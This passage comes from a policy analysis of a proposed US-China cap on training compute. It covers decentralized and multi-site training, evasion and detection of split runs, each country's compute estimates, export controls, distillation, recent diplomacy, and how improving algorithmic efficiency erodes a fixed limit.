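A large company can link its own data centres. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Volunteers and small firms can instead pool machines over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) treats this community training as separate from training by the big cloud companies. Partners in different countries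 can also share a run, each supplying some of the hardware. A small example is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained with approved contributors. It used at most 112 H100 chips at a time, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

The main concern for a cap of 10^26 operations between the United States and China would be linked data centres, because their owners already have enough chips to exceed it. Shared runs raise a legal problem, since each partner can say that its own part was under the limit. Runs pooled over the internet matter least for now because they are much too small to reach the cap, and their organisers have mostly published the finished models, which gives both governments the same access to them.

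### Why the chips had to be close together

In the usual training method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group computes an adjustment to the parameters, and all the groups then apply the average of these adjustments, which keeps the copies identical. Chips update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

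Cables inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections, without changing the method, would take 5,000 years.

Large companies can link distant training sites by laying their own fibre. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of cable. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel that distance, while the chips take about five seconds to compute each training step. Exchanging data between sites would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

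The other solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, communication falls about 500-fold. The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the final model slightly worse.

In a newer version, the sites no longer wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that models trained this way did about as well on standard tests as models trained normally. Their largest comparison took about 3 × 10^22 operations, so it is weak evidence about a run of 10^26 operations, more than three thousand times bigger. Douillard (2026) reports in the announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using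 links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing connections between data centres can provide that speed.

Spreading a run over many sites makes training less efficient, which helps a compute cap slightly. Epoch AI cites results for the original DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting training compute by a third. A cap applies to the number of operations performed, however well the developer uses them, so 10^26 operations over eight sites might produce a model no better than about 7 × 10^25 at one. A developer that intends to stay within the limit therefore has no reason to spread a run to get a better model.

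### The runs published so far

The operation counts for the pooled runs below come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. The last row gives the largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025, for comparison.

| Run | Where it ran | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved partners | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06% |
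| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet, approved partners | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | Internet, open to anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.03% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Company data centre | Not published | Not published | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 times |

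Covenant-72B was the largest published run of its kind when it came out. About 20 participants each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449*. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%) and lower on several others, after training on about half as much text.

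Joining that run cost around $50 an hour, which Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* notes is more than almost anyone can pay. Macrocosmos has since announced distributed training at the 100-billion-parameter scale, though parameter count alone does not determine how many operations a run took. Pluralis-8B was a smaller model but a harder test of pooling, because most of its 330 contributed machines were consumer hardware that joined and left throughout its 40-day run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that it got 63% as much training out of its chips as a normal H100 cluster would.

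Epoch AI estimates that the largest pooled runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, pooled runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. They would reach a fixed cap sooner, because the frontier keeps growing and the cap doesn't. At 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^26 operations around the end of 2027.

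Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last, mainly because gathering enough chips is difficult. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak it could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin, around $30 billion, could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 operations, but it would need a similar commercial incentive, and nobody has shown that one exists for pooled training.

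### Adding up the parts

Suppose a company trains one model at five sites with 30,000 H100s each. In 29 days each site performs 3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26, which is 50% over a cap of 10^26. Each site draws about 39 megawatts, so satellites should find all five. But the sites would look much the same in satellite images if each were training a separate model, which would be legal because each model would use only 3 × 10^25 operations.

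New fibre between the sites would be a clue if the company used the conventional method, but a weaker one if the sites exchanged updates rarely enough to use existing links. Training across sites doesn't prove bad intent either, because Douillard recommends it as a way to use idle or older chips. A cap of 10^26 would remove the strongest motive for it, though. Epoch AI expects companies to link distant sites mostly when they can't get enough power in one place. One large site can reach the cap in a month, whereas Epoch AI's hypothetical run was 500 times larger than the cap.

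The limit therefore has to apply to the model, wherever it was trained. Developers would list every site that contributed to a run, including rented ones, and the owner of each site would list the runs it hosted. Inspectors could then compare the two lists. If a site's records showed 3 × 10^25 operations for a customer that had not declared the site, inspectors could ask about the discrepancy. The comparison requires records from several companies, which an inspector at a single site does not have.

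The agreement must also specify who is responsible for a model's total training compute. Suppose an American company and partners in two other countries each contribute 5 × 10^25 operations to one model. If each government is responsible only for chips on its own territory, nobody has broken the cap, even though the total of 1.5 × 10^26 exceeds it. Holding only the project's leader responsible does not work either, because the partners could choose a leader from a country outside the agreement.

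The simplest rule would count a training run's full compute against every state whose companies or territory took part. If three states took part, the same operations would be counted three times. That would be unfair if each country had a yearly limit on its total operations, but it does no harm under a cap on single models, because all that matters is whether the run exceeds the cap. The United States and China would each have to keep their own companies out of any run over the cap, even one based in a country that had not signed the agreement.

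Open networks are a harder case. In the Pluralis run, no participant held the whole model, and Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. But Pluralis Research chose the model and the data, and used its own service to control which machines could join. A government could reasonably hold the organiser responsible and not the owners of the individual machines, though this would fail if the organiser stayed anonymous. A state could also set up a supposedly open project to hide its own run, which is another reason to count the full compute total against every state with a large share of the machines on its territory.

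### Why a higher line is easier to watch

In December 2025, Epoch AI measured the network then training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would take 13 days to reach 10^24 operations and three and a half years to reach 10^26. A cap of 10^24, which MIRI's draft treaty uses, would limit leading laboratories in both countries to a level that a volunteer network could reach. Each government would also have to police its own participants in such networks.

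A higher line also forces a secret developer to do more things that somebody might notice. One inconspicuous site with 1,000 H100s is enough for 10^24 operations in a month, but 10^26 in the same time would take at least a hundred such sites, and more after allowing for the compute wasted by spreading out the run. If inspectors had, to take an invented figure, a 2% chance of finding any particular site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the hundred. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a good cover story might protect every site. A higher line also permits much more capable models.

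### Finding the parts

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed current and proposed compute thresholds without using any site large enough to require reporting, although the estimates become less certain at the largest scales. Rahman, who works at MIRI, thinks a combination of ordinary measures could make such runs detectable again.

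The most useful measure is probably a register of chips, in which owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap them. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to catch smuggling to China, and the MIRI draft would require owners to register even fairly small clusters. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computation and so takes more chips in total, which means more chips would have to be missing from the register. Rahman would make registration depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. If chips also had to prove their location, a large group that stopped responding would be a warning sign. But many chips already in use lack the firmware for this, and developers can mix old chips with new ones.

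A run spread over many sites also needs more people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would set up a similar scheme for reporting breaches of chip export rules. Rahman wants one for unauthorised training too.

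Financial records could reveal large purchases that a buyer has divided up. Banks already watch for customers who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, and auditors could look for the same pattern in chip orders. Inspectors could follow up leads at short notice, as they did under New START, which allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Evidence from one site may point to the others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because a training run can continue after losing one site.

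These measures were mostly designed for companies, but a limit between rivals has to work on governments. Rahman rates informant programmes as highly effective against private developers but of little use against a state. A chip register with location checks is rated high against developers and medium against states, and inspections are rated medium against both. A technician at a secret government site in China would take an enormous risk by reporting it to an American agency, and Chinese regulators could choose not to look at the purchases. American companies face journalists, shareholders and courts, so Beijing would probably learn more from informants and accounts than Washington would. An agreement could narrow that gap by giving each side's inspectors direct access to the other's chip register and a fixed number of visits to sites they choose.

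## Whether one number limits both the United States and China

Inspection rights are worth bargaining over only if the cap would stop both countries from doing something they would otherwise do. American companies use far more compute than Chinese companies to train their largest models, so one number can restrain the United States without restraining China.

### The largest models in each country

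Epoch AI publishes the fullest list of training-compute estimates, which dates from about mid-2025. Where a developer has disclosed a model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch AI calculates the compute. Otherwise it often infers a figure from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

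The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the compute used to pre-train newer Chinese models. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, reports 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion training tokens in *Kimi K2* (2025), which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Its next model, Kimi K3, uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used, pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

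| Model | Developer | Operations | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI, US | 5 × 10^26 | Approximate |
| Grok-3 (2025) | xAI, US | 4.6 × 10^26 | Good |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Anthropic, US | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | OpenAI, US | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot, China | about 2 × 10^25 | Assumes the amount of text |
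| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Good |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek, China | 9.7 × 10^24 | Good, pre-training only |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot, China | 3 × 10^24 | Good, pre-training only |

Epoch AI's list also includes two earlier Chinese models that may be larger than any of these, GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 (a low-precision estimate) and ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25. The largest Chinese run that outsiders have estimated is therefore around 2 to 4 × 10^25, and the largest American one is more than ten times that.

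The American figures are probably out of date. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the largest run would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025. The newsletter TheWhiteBox believes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos have passed 10^27, but it does not explain its basis, and little besides that growth trend supports the claim.

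In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. If Chinese training compute grew 2.9-fold a year from Kimi K3's level, it would reach 10^26 operations around the beginning of 2028 and 10^27 in early 2030.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might get there sooner. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company was pre-training a model of about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* notes that Reuters could not confirm the story and that the final size was still undecided. If the model uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3, and trains on 33 trillion tokens, pre-training would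 take between 6 × 10^25 and 7.4 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning could then push the total past 10^26.

### What China has the chips to train

Chinese companies have trained smaller models, but China as a whole could train larger ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, Epoch AI's figure for 2026, the United States has about 14 million and China about 2 million.

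Two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached slightly higher figures for China. One counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and got about 2.7 million. The other estimated how much compute China's AI services must need and got 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* They did not compare notes until both had finished, but the second writer says the two errors might cancel by chance.

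A run of 10^26 operations needs 100,000 H100s for 29 days, which is less than 4% of the Chinese stock of 2.7 million. A tenth of that stock could do 10^27 in three and a half months. One site might be enough for the smaller run. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. It estimates that another very large American site has 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 has at least that many, Horinger has about 50,000 and could finish the run in two months.

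These figures are theoretical. The stock belongs to many competing companies, most of it is probably busy serving customers, and Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for years. Still, the Chinese government could decide to gather 100,000 chips for one run if it thought the result important enough. A cap of 10^26 would remove that option, so it would constrain China, though much less than it would constrain the United States.

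### Who would have to cut back

The table compares each candidate cap with the largest estimated run in each country, Grok 4 for the United States and GLM-4-Plus for China.

| Cap | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run | Who would have to train smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500 times the cap | 36 times | Both |
| 10^25 | 50 times | 3.6 times | Both, China only slightly |
| 10^26 | 5 times | about a third | The United States |
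| 10^27 | half | 4% | Neither, or the United States if newer runs are as large as reported |

If the two governments set the limit at 10^27 operations and no Chinese company could reach it before 2030, the agreement would not change China's behaviour until then. An American government that feared models above the limit could stop its own companies from training them without an agreement, and one that did not fear them would have no reason to sign.

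An agreement at 10^26 or 10^27 could still be worth having as a promise about the future. China would be agreeing not to cross a line that it expects to reach in a few years, and governments sometimes find it easier to give up what they do not yet have. But the limit would restrict the United States immediately, and the United States would learn whether China would keep its promise only once China caught up.

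A lower cap restrains both countries, but by very different amounts. At 10^25, American companies would have to shrink their largest runs at least 50-fold. Moonshot would have to halve the compute used to train Kimi K3. DeepSeek could retrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost unchanged, but if the rule counts compute used after pre-training, another 3% would put the model over the cap. The commercial stakes are also unequal, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

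Both governments can see from public estimates that a single limit would require a 50-fold cut by the United States and a fourfold cut by China. In the bargaining experiments, players considered who would get what before they paid any attention to which option was conspicuous, so a familiar number is unlikely to distract either government from that difference. An American negotiator could ask for equal proportional cuts instead, as the Soviet Union did when it had more troops in Europe. A tenfold cut would cap the United States at 5 × 10^25 and China at 3.6 × 10^24, which would require China to accept a permanent ratio of 14 to one.

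Of the four powers of ten, 10^25 comes closest to limiting both countries today, but only because Chinese runs cluster around it. A duty to declare large runs would be easier to balance than a cap, since both countries would have several models to declare at 10^25 and neither would have to shrink its runs. At 10^26, China would receive American declarations but might have none to send back.

### Models that already exist

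Any agreement with a cap below 5 × 10^26 would have to settle what happens to Grok 4 and the other models already above it. If the agreement exempted them, American companies would keep models that no Chinese company could legally match in training compute. They could also distill the exempt models into strong new models, which would stay under the cap unless the counting rule included the exempt models' compute.

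Deleting the large models would remove that advantage, but a trained model fits on a few hard drives, so an inspector could watch a company erase one and still not know whether someone had kept a copy. The companies would also lose the products that earn most of their revenue, for the sake of an agreement that might collapse the next year.

As a compromise, the governments could let companies keep running models already over the cap but not train them further. A rule like California's would automatically bar further training of these models because it adds later training to the original total. The American advantage would shrink as those models aged and both countries trained new ones under the same cap.

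The United States and China could also set the cap at the size of the largest existing training run. No company would have to delete a model. American companies would have to stop scaling up, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up, leaving the two countries equal, at least in the size of their training runs. American policymakers would see this as giving up their lead and getting nothing in return.

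### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit Chinese training by restricting sales of advanced chips. In Washington's view, these controls partly achieve what a cap would, without restraining any American company. In its paper *2028* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic argues for tightening them, citing a study that found stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

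China's domestic chip production will not close the gap with the United States soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But China also gets compute despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI says American rules generally allow. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, thinks this makes part of the controls pointless, according to The Decoder. American policy has also shifted. Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a stronger chip than the one whose sales to China had been on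 hold.

Easing chip export controls is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for a cap with inspections. It would also make the cap more reciprocal, because a China with more chips would be giving up larger training runs. But China would get the chips first. If the agreement later broke down, it could train the models it had promised not to train, and in the meantime it would be more tempted to cheat. The United States could release chips in stages as inspections proved reliable, but Beijing would then be opening its data centres in exchange for sales that Washington could stop at any time.

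If U.S. export controls on chips stayed in place alongside a cap, Beijing would have its own complaint, because both countries' companies would face the limit on the size of a training run but Chinese companies would also face a shortage of chips.

### Distillation and the size of the gap

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in ability than in compute. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the frontier. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it topped a leaderboard where people compare web-development work without knowing which model produced it.

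Distillation may be part of the explanation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with advanced American ones. Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation clearly contributed to K3's success but comes nowhere near explaining all of it, and that K3's benchmark scores overstate its abilities. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena runs the leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

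The dispute matters to the bargain because distillation changes what each side would lose. If Chinese companies can get most of an American model's ability with a tenth of the compute, a cap of 10^25 would barely slow them as long as they can distill strong American models. But if American companies stopped at 10^26, those models would stop getting larger, and a country that relied on them would slow down too. An American cap would then partly restrain China even without China's signature. The size of this effect would depend on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, which the companies that know have reasons not to disclose.

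American companies have the opposite worry. If they believe that Chinese rivals copy whatever they publish, they will think a cap on training limits their own compute-heavy work but not the copying, which takes much less compute. An agreement could address this objection in principle by counting the teacher model's compute toward the student model's total. But an inspector would have to show whose outputs a laboratory had trained on, and two governments that already disagree about Kimi K3 would probably disagree about that too.

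### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Artificial intelligence was high on the September agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

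After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue, due to meet in November, on the technology's risks and benefits. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what notices each side would send.

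In prepared remarks on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen the following week, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

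None of these announcements contains a limit on training compute or a threshold above which the two governments would tell each other about training runs. The public accounts are short, so officials may have raised the idea in private. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He would therefore be unlikely to accept a limit of 10^26 operations, which for now would restrain only the United States.

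Chinese officials do not appear to have taken a public position on compute thresholds. Beijing's proposals have focused on institutions, and the nearest thing to a Chinese threshold is still the scholars' 2024 draft law, which gave no figure. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the September agreements because working-level talks and crisis channels could make stability between the two countries more durable. His argument for regular contact does not depend on any limits.

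### What each side suspects

Some American critics think Beijing wants AI arms control because it would not bind both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also think China is behind in models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it as it tries to speed up.

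The two reasons apply to different caps. At 10^26, Chinese companies have little reason to cheat yet, and Beijing would gain simply from American restraint. At 10^24 or 10^25, the cap would hold back China's own leading companies, so Beijing would gain from the delay only if it cheated. Dodge and Hochberg's case is therefore strongest against a high cap. Against a low one, it depends on inspections failing. They say that computing time, trained models and engineers cannot be inspected or capped, which is too strong for large data centres but fair for what goes on inside them. They also compare China to the Soviet Union, which they say did not keep its nuclear agreements. American officials accused the Soviets of this for years over underground tests, until better measurements ruled out any major violation.

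Beijing has reason to suspect the opposite, that a limit would freeze an American lead. Chinese officials do not seem to have made this argument about compute caps in public, but American statements could support it. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that tighter export controls and curbs on distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will be most productive while the United States is far ahead. Anthropic has Chinese competitors and does not speak for the government, but the Trump administration has also described AI as a race to win. A Chinese official could add that a cap on single training runs does not limit the number of chips, and that the United States has about seven times as many as China. American companies could therefore still run more experiments and serve more customers.

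Bessent, by contrast, talks about guarding against shared risks. There is also some sign of shared concern below the level of governments. Anthropic, which also warns about the Chinese state, writes that a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy circles worry about AI safety. But it adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

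A strong enough shared fear could make an unequal bargain acceptable. Suppose both governments came to believe that a model trained with 10^28 operations might cause a disaster in both countries. The United States would then gain from a cap even if it gave up ten times as much as China did, because the cap would also protect it from models its own companies might train. Neither government has published anything suggesting that it holds such a belief about any particular compute threshold.

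The number each government proposed would be some evidence of its motives. Beijing could propose 10^26 and give up almost nothing at present, and Washington could propose 10^25 with an exemption for existing models and keep its lead. Each side would find it harder to dismiss an offer as a manoeuvre if the other had to give something up, as with a Chinese offer of 10^25 with inspections or a US offer to stop further training of the largest American models.

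## How better algorithms change what a fixed number allows

Whatever limit the two governments chose, a training run of that size would produce a more capable model every year without anyone breaking the agreement. Researchers keep finding better model designs, mixtures of training text and rules for adjusting the parameters, so each operation achieves more. Ansari lists these gains among the principal threats to governing AI through compute. They are also the main obstacle to a durable limit, because a fixed number comes to allow more capability than it was chosen to represent.

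### Effective compute and drift

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, grows g-fold a year. After t years, a run of C operations trains a model as capable as one that would have needed

C × g^t

operations at the start. That product is the run's effective compute. To hold capability constant, a limit L must fall after t years to

L / g^t.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), it grows 27-fold in three years. A permitted run of 10^26 operations can then achieve what took 2.7 × 10^27 when the agreement began. To allow only what it did at the start, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24, slightly less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Efficiency grows tenfold every 1 / log₁₀(g) years, which is about 2.1 years at threefold annual growth and one year at tenfold.

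This drift also makes dangerous training possible at sites that are hard to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. By the same arithmetic, three years after a 10^26 run, anyone with 1,000 H100s could match its capability in three and a half months of training. Satellites cannot reliably pick out a site that small, and the run would be legal under an unchanged cap.

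### How researchers estimate the gain

To tell how much compute a better method saves, researchers need a fixed measure of performance. Most use the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and raising that probability to 50% would lower the loss to 0.69.

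Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 such measurements, made on two standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which newer models could use their parameters and data more efficiently than older ones. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold reduction each year. MIRI and many others get their figure of threefold a year from this estimate.

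Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that progress by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced in language models after 2017. The 2024 estimate of the gain over the whole period was 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues closed most of that gap by allowing for methods that help more as runs get larger, which brought their extrapolated gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

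Estimates for recent models are higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Their direct estimates of efficiency gains range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and they call the method unreliable. Davidson (2026) reports hearing rumours of tenfold gains a year in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, and MIRI also thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold a year.

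Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whether they include post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements add a further threefold gain a year. Multiplied by the threefold gain in pre-training, the total is about ninefold a year.

The table applies the formulas to a limit of 10^26 operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 run is worth after three years | Limit that would hold capability constant | Years each power of ten lasts |
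|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 5.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 |
| 3 (the usual figure) | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 5.3 (fast end of the 2024 interval) | 1.5 × 10^28 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 |
| 10 (the 2025 median, and the rumours) | 10^29 | 10^23 | 1 |

Even at the slowest rate, better algorithms would cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of ten within four years. If one government believed algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year and the other 10-fold, the limits they thought right would differ by a factor of about 100 after three years.

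More careful measurement might not settle how fast algorithms are improving, because Gundlach and colleagues show that the answer depends on which old method serves as the baseline. They imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays constant at about double when measured against an ordinary transformer. Each government could pick the baseline that suited it and defend the choice with good experiments.

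### The jump in OpenAI's record

Until recently outsiders had almost no data on how efficient the leading companies were. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, before post-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

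Two days later METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one at the later pace.

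The record alone cannot show that g has risen sharply, because both larger runs and better methods lower the loss. OpenAI plotted its results against dates instead of training compute, so Raschka would like to see the same chart with operations on the horizontal axis. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

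The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, gw writes, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined the research accumulated over that time. The company then had plenty of unused compute for larger runs. On this reading, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten. The measurements are also in doubt because the test sample is small, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact.

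gw's explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold speed-up. It isn't much comfort to a treaty negotiator, though, since it means that years of improvement can reach a finished model all at once. Two governments that had settled on a limit by extrapolating from 2025 would have been badly wrong by the following summer.

The same record shows that measuring only pre-training efficiency leaves out much of the progress. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming out almost three years apart, so OpenAI must have made most of its progress between them after pre-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on Epoch AI's combined index still rose about half as fast as the best open models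 improved overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but two combined measures of capability, including Epoch AI's, show no corresponding break. To explain the gap, METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output when they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

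### Old abilities for less compute

Most of these estimates measure how much compute a developer needs to reproduce performance that somebody has already reached. Under a cap, the important quantity is how good the best model trained with 10^26 operations can become. The two may not improve at the same rate.

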